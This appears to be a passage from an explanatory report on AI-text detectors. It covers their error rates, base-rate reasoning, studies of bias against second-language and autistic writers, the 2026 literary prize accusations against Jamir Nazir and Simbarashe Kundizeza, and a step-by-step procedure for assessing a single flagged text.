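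The rate was 31% for non-English articles and 8% for English ones. Russell and colleagues tested whether machine translation could cause false flags by translating 300 articles into 12 languages. Translation lowered Pangram's scores on average, and it made Pangram miss AI text more often than it caused a false flag. This makes translation a less likely explanation for the higher non-English rate, but the test used only one translation model and can't rule it out.

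They also compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled human and half AI-generated. The two detectors agreed on 88.2%. With equal halves, guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

(0.882 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.764

Agreement does not prove that either detector is right. The two detectors agreed on 98.4% of the articles that Pangram labelled human, but on 78.4% of those it labelled AI-generated. Russell and colleagues suspect that much of the disagreement comes from how the two detectors treat mixed articles.

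If those rates held for the whole collection, excluding mixed articles, GPTZero would flag about 10,400 articles and Pangram about 9,800. The totals are close, but the detectors would disagree on about 4,800 individual articles. This calculation is rough because the disagreement on human articles is based on only eight cases. Russell and colleagues decline to say who or what wrote any particular article.

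## Deciding about one text and one author

An editor or teacher with a flagged text needs to know how likely it is that a machine wrote it. That probability depends on both the detector's error rates and how common machine-generated text is among texts from the same source.

### What a flag means

Take 1,000 texts and a detector that catches 90% of the machine-written ones:

| Machine-written texts | False positive rate | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
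|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 (1%) | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 10 (1%) | 0.01% | 9 | 0.1 | 99% |

The first two rows use the same detector. In the second, machine texts are so rare that the false flags slightly outnumber the correct ones. The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

If a detector flags 90% of machine-written texts and 1% of human-written ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a text is machine-written by 90. If one text in 100 is machine-written, a flag raises those odds from 1:99 to 90:99, which is a probability of 48%.

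The best current detectors have measured false positive rates close to the rate in the last row, but these are averages over test collections. If such a detector wrongly flags 1% of lyrical short stories, the relevant row for the judge of a story prize is the second. Disputes about a single flag are therefore often about which false positive rate applies.

False positives may also fall repeatedly on the same people. At a false positive rate of 1%, a student who hands in 40 essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. But writing habits persist, so a few students probably collect several false flags while most never get one. A second flag on the same student's work is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the errors were independent.

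The percentage a detector reports is not the probability that a machine wrote the text. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her 2019 book, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). One detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage. Language models in 2019 were too weak to have written it, so the right probability was close to zero. NPR suggests that a language model may have memorised the book during training.

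### When a second detector adds little

If two detectors both have the rates in the second row and make their errors independently, flags from both multiply the odds by 90 × 90, and the second flag raises the probability that the text is machine-generated from 48% to 99%. The second flag adds much less if the detectors rely on the same cues. For example, the second detector might wrongly flag half of the human texts that the first wrongly flagged. If it still catches 90% of the machine texts, its flag multiplies the odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and the probability rises from 48% to 62%.

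Different detectors can wrongly flag the same texts. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from the TOEFL language test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as machine-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, compared with the three or so expected at most if their errors had been independent.

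Two tools can even be the same detector under different names. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared a free online tool with a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. Their scores matched to two decimal places, presumably because the tool was running OpenAI's model.

A second detector is more useful when its errors differ from the first's. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 flagged none of the 1,593 web pages that an open detector had wrongly flagged. With 95% confidence, Pangram 4 repeats fewer than 0.2% of that detector's false flags on similar pages.

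### Whose writing resembles machine text

People also write formal, predictable prose, often because they were taught to. Academic conventions favour stock phrases and the nominalisations that language models overuse. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes research in which literature reviews were especially likely to be wrongly flagged as machine-generated, presumably because they are formulaic. Second-language writers may also be predictable because they choose from fewer words and safer constructions.

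The study by Liang and colleagues made the risk to second-language writers widely known. The seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays by Chinese writers, compared with about 5% of the essays by American eighth-graders. The two groups also differed in age, assignment and schooling, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing in a second language.

Liang and colleagues therefore changed the vocabulary as well. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged fell to 12%. When it simplified the American essays, the share rose to 57%. This supports their explanation that limited vocabulary caused the flags, although ChatGPT's own wording may account for some of the new flags on the American essays. Most of the detectors used GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

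The companies replied with new tests. In 2024, Emi and Spero of Pangram Labs tested their detector on the 91 TOEFL essays, which they had kept out of its training, and it flagged none of them. That result alone could still fit a false positive rate of up to 3%. But the detector also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school students learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities. GPTZero reported in 2023 that its updated detector flagged 7.7% of the TOEFL essays, or 1.1% excluding those it labelled only as possible AI content.

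An independent study, *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026), compared Czech essays by foreign learners and by native school pupils. None of the three types of detector tested, one of them commercial, was systematically biased against the learners. The learners' essays were less predictable to a language model, with a log-perplexity of 3.48 against 3.19 for the pupils' essays. Grammatical errors make a text less predictable, and in Czech, which has many word endings, they outweighed the effect of a small vocabulary.

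The kind of text mattered far more than whether a learner or a pupil wrote it. The simplest detector, which counts words, wrongly flagged 8.7% of the learners' essays and 6.2% of the pupils' as machine-generated, a difference that could be due to chance. It also wrongly flagged 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT. The evidence on fluent second-language writers is thinner because that comparison had only 29 texts on each side.

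Not all recent results are reassuring. Kirichenko cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems labelled essays by learners of English as machine-written more often. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open detectors on over 200,000 texts, grouped by categories such as dialect, age and formality, and found consistent differences between groups. The main problem was low recall, meaning that the detectors missed machine text imitating the style of some groups. This is unequal treatment, but not evidence that people in those groups face more false accusations.

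Correcting a second-language writer's English can make the text more or less likely to be mistaken for machine writing, depending on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers before and after professional editing. For texts from before ChatGPT, the editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained detector, from 17% to 8%.

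Park and colleagues tested 13 open detectors, whose false positive rates before any editing ranged from 0% to 100%. These extremes mostly show how much the threshold matters, because the study put all the scores on one scale and applied a single cut-off. Binoculars flagged almost nothing, but the study included no machine texts, so it is unknown whether Binoculars would have caught any at that threshold. The study also did not test commercial detectors or native writers.

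### The study of autistic writing

Autistic students and academics have reported false accusations, and some suspect that their formal or repetitive style is to blame. Chambers and Kelley tested this on 59,947 Reddit posts. They took one post per author from 13 forums about autism and 12 general forums with similar long, personal posts. They removed posts from the general forums that mentioned autism or came from people who also wrote in the autism forums, and tried to remove posts by relatives of autistic people.

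OpenAI's 2019 detector, built to recognise GPT-2, flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The autism posts were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on 33,216 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The detector still flagged more of the autism posts, 1.7% against 1.2%. After adjustment for features such as sentence length and perplexity, the odds of a flag were 50% higher for posts from the autism forums.

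The cause is unclear. Posts in the autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable than the others, so low perplexity cannot explain the result. The two groups of posts also covered different topics, and the researchers inferred who was autistic from where people posted, which probably makes any real difference harder to detect. The study is a reason to test current detectors on autistic writers, but it cannot show whether Pangram or a model judge has the same bias.

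### The accusations of 2026

In May 2026 readers accused the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove", a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The accusation was based on the story's many sentences of the form "not x, but y" and on a Pangram test that labelled its opening paragraphs as AI-generated (Lovelace, *Story award rejects claim winner used AI, despite mounting evidence*). Someone also ran Pangram on every winning story since 2012, and it found at least some AI use in stories by two other writers (Kejera, 2026, *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*).

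The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, had not used detectors. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) that submitting unpublished fiction to them would raise questions of consent and ownership. The prize received 7,806 entries, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), so a detector with a 1% false positive rate could also have wrongly flagged up to 78 writers.

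Many people mocked *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, for asking Claude whether AI had written it. *Frontier models need only one text* defends the idea, arguing that it was only a few months early, but its good results come from newer models and don't validate Claude's answer in May. In *Rausing Statement*, *Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), accepted that nobody might ever know, and warned that an AI-generated critique of the stories might itself be biased.

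The Foundation then spent a month on a review without AI tools. It questioned all the regional winners about how they had worked, and it examined their drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, announced that the Foundation was satisfied that the writers had not used AI to write the winning stories. Nazir later won the overall prize, and *Granta* ended its partnership with the competition.

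In October *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the story that had just won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing. Kundizeza denied using AI. The prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, heard of the allegation on a Friday and the article appeared that Sunday, according to the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026). She objected that the magazine had not waited for an investigation.

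The Caine Prize did investigate, and the award stands. The prize interviewed the author, the judges and the story's first publisher, and an independent forensic investigator analysed the drafts' metadata. The prize's *Press* page reports four earlier drafts, up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and no evidence that generative AI had produced the story.

*The Atlantic* defended its report by telling NPR that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winning stories as fully human (*A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026). But 25 stories without a flag show only, with 95% confidence, that Pangram wrongly flags fewer than about 11% of such stories. The magazine's case depends on Pangram's much larger tests, and on whether the texts in them resemble the story in question.

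All the writers in this year's prize scandals were nonwhite, and Wakatama calls the accusations racism. Kejera argues that detectors are unreliable and biased against "non-standard" English. NPR replies that the best-known evidence for such bias, the 2023 study, predates Pangram, and that most studies of Pangram have found no false flags on non-native English. But bias can also come from the choice of what to check. If people test ten times as many stories by one group as by another, a detector with the same false-positive rate for both groups will still produce about ten times as many false flags for the first group.

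The ghostwriter Sally McGraw told NPR in October that a prospective client had rejected her sample after several detectors flagged it, though she had written it herself. The client said the decision was based on experience and fit. McGraw has since given up em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas to make her writing look more human. She did not know which detectors the client had used, so she could not tell whether their flags were independent evidence.

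Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told NPR that his detector can make mistakes, particularly on short texts. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, compared the atmosphere around detectors to witch hunts, but also pointed out that authors and publishers lose their readers' trust when machine text goes undetected.

### Is "human or AI" the right question?

*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, by Olivier Las Vergnas, objects to asking whether a text is AI-written. It describes two hypothetical researchers, one who has a model construct an argument and accepts it unexamined, and another who develops the same argument in a long dialogue with the model, testing each step. Both then ask the model to write up the argument and get identical texts, so no detector, however accurate, can tell the two cases apart. Las Vergnas concludes that anyone assessing intellectual work should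 look at records of how it developed, such as conversation logs, successive versions and accounts of decisions.

The argument is sound for a teacher who wants to know whether a student did the thinking. It is weaker where the rule is about the wording, as in a prize for stories people write themselves. Las Vergnas accepts that detectors can classify wording accurately, and that records of the process are partial and don't prove a person was in control. The article gives no data on how many people use models the way the second researcher does.

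### A procedure for one text

1. Define what the rule prohibits before testing anything. It might forbid generated wording, undeclared use or any use at all. If it permits AI proofreading, a "mixed" label may describe something allowed. The Caine Prize will require declarations about AI from publishers and shortlisted writers in 2027.

2. Check that somebody has measured the detector's false positive rate on texts of that length, language and kind. Be wary of a flag on anything published years ago, like Shane's book.

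3. Read the flagged passages, and if possible have somebody else read them who doesn't know about the flag. Kirichenko cites research in which an "AI" label changed readers' judgements more than the text itself did. References that don't exist, or results that don't match the student's data, are worth more than a "delve" or an em dash because someone can verify them. But people also make such mistakes, so they are reasons to ask questions.

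4. Ask for drafts, notes and version history. A file that grew over weeks, with false starts and reordered paragraphs, supports the author's account. It isn't conclusive, since somebody can retype generated text slowly. Missing drafts prove little either, because many people overwrite a single file.

5. Hear the author before deciding. Show them the passages and the detector's result, and ask why they chose a source, what they cut and where the idea came from. Allow for nerves, disability and the difficulty of explaining oneself in a second language. A good explanation shows that the author understands the text, which may settle the matter if the rule is about thinking but not if it is about wording.

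6. Match the evidence to the consequence. A flag alone justifies a closer look. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, warns against using its report as the only basis for action against a student. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that suspicions about a submission should lead to a rejection, "not an accusation". This protects the writer's reputation, but a writer who never learns of the suspicion can't answer it.

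Suppose a student's essay has been flagged, and the chance that a machine wrote it is 48%. Suppose also that four in five honest students can produce a convincing version history, but only one in five of those who generated their essays can. The chance that a machine wrote the essay then falls to 19% if the student produces one and rises to 78% if the student can't. A 78% chance may justify asking for a new essay written under supervision, but more than one in five students expelled on that basis would be innocent.
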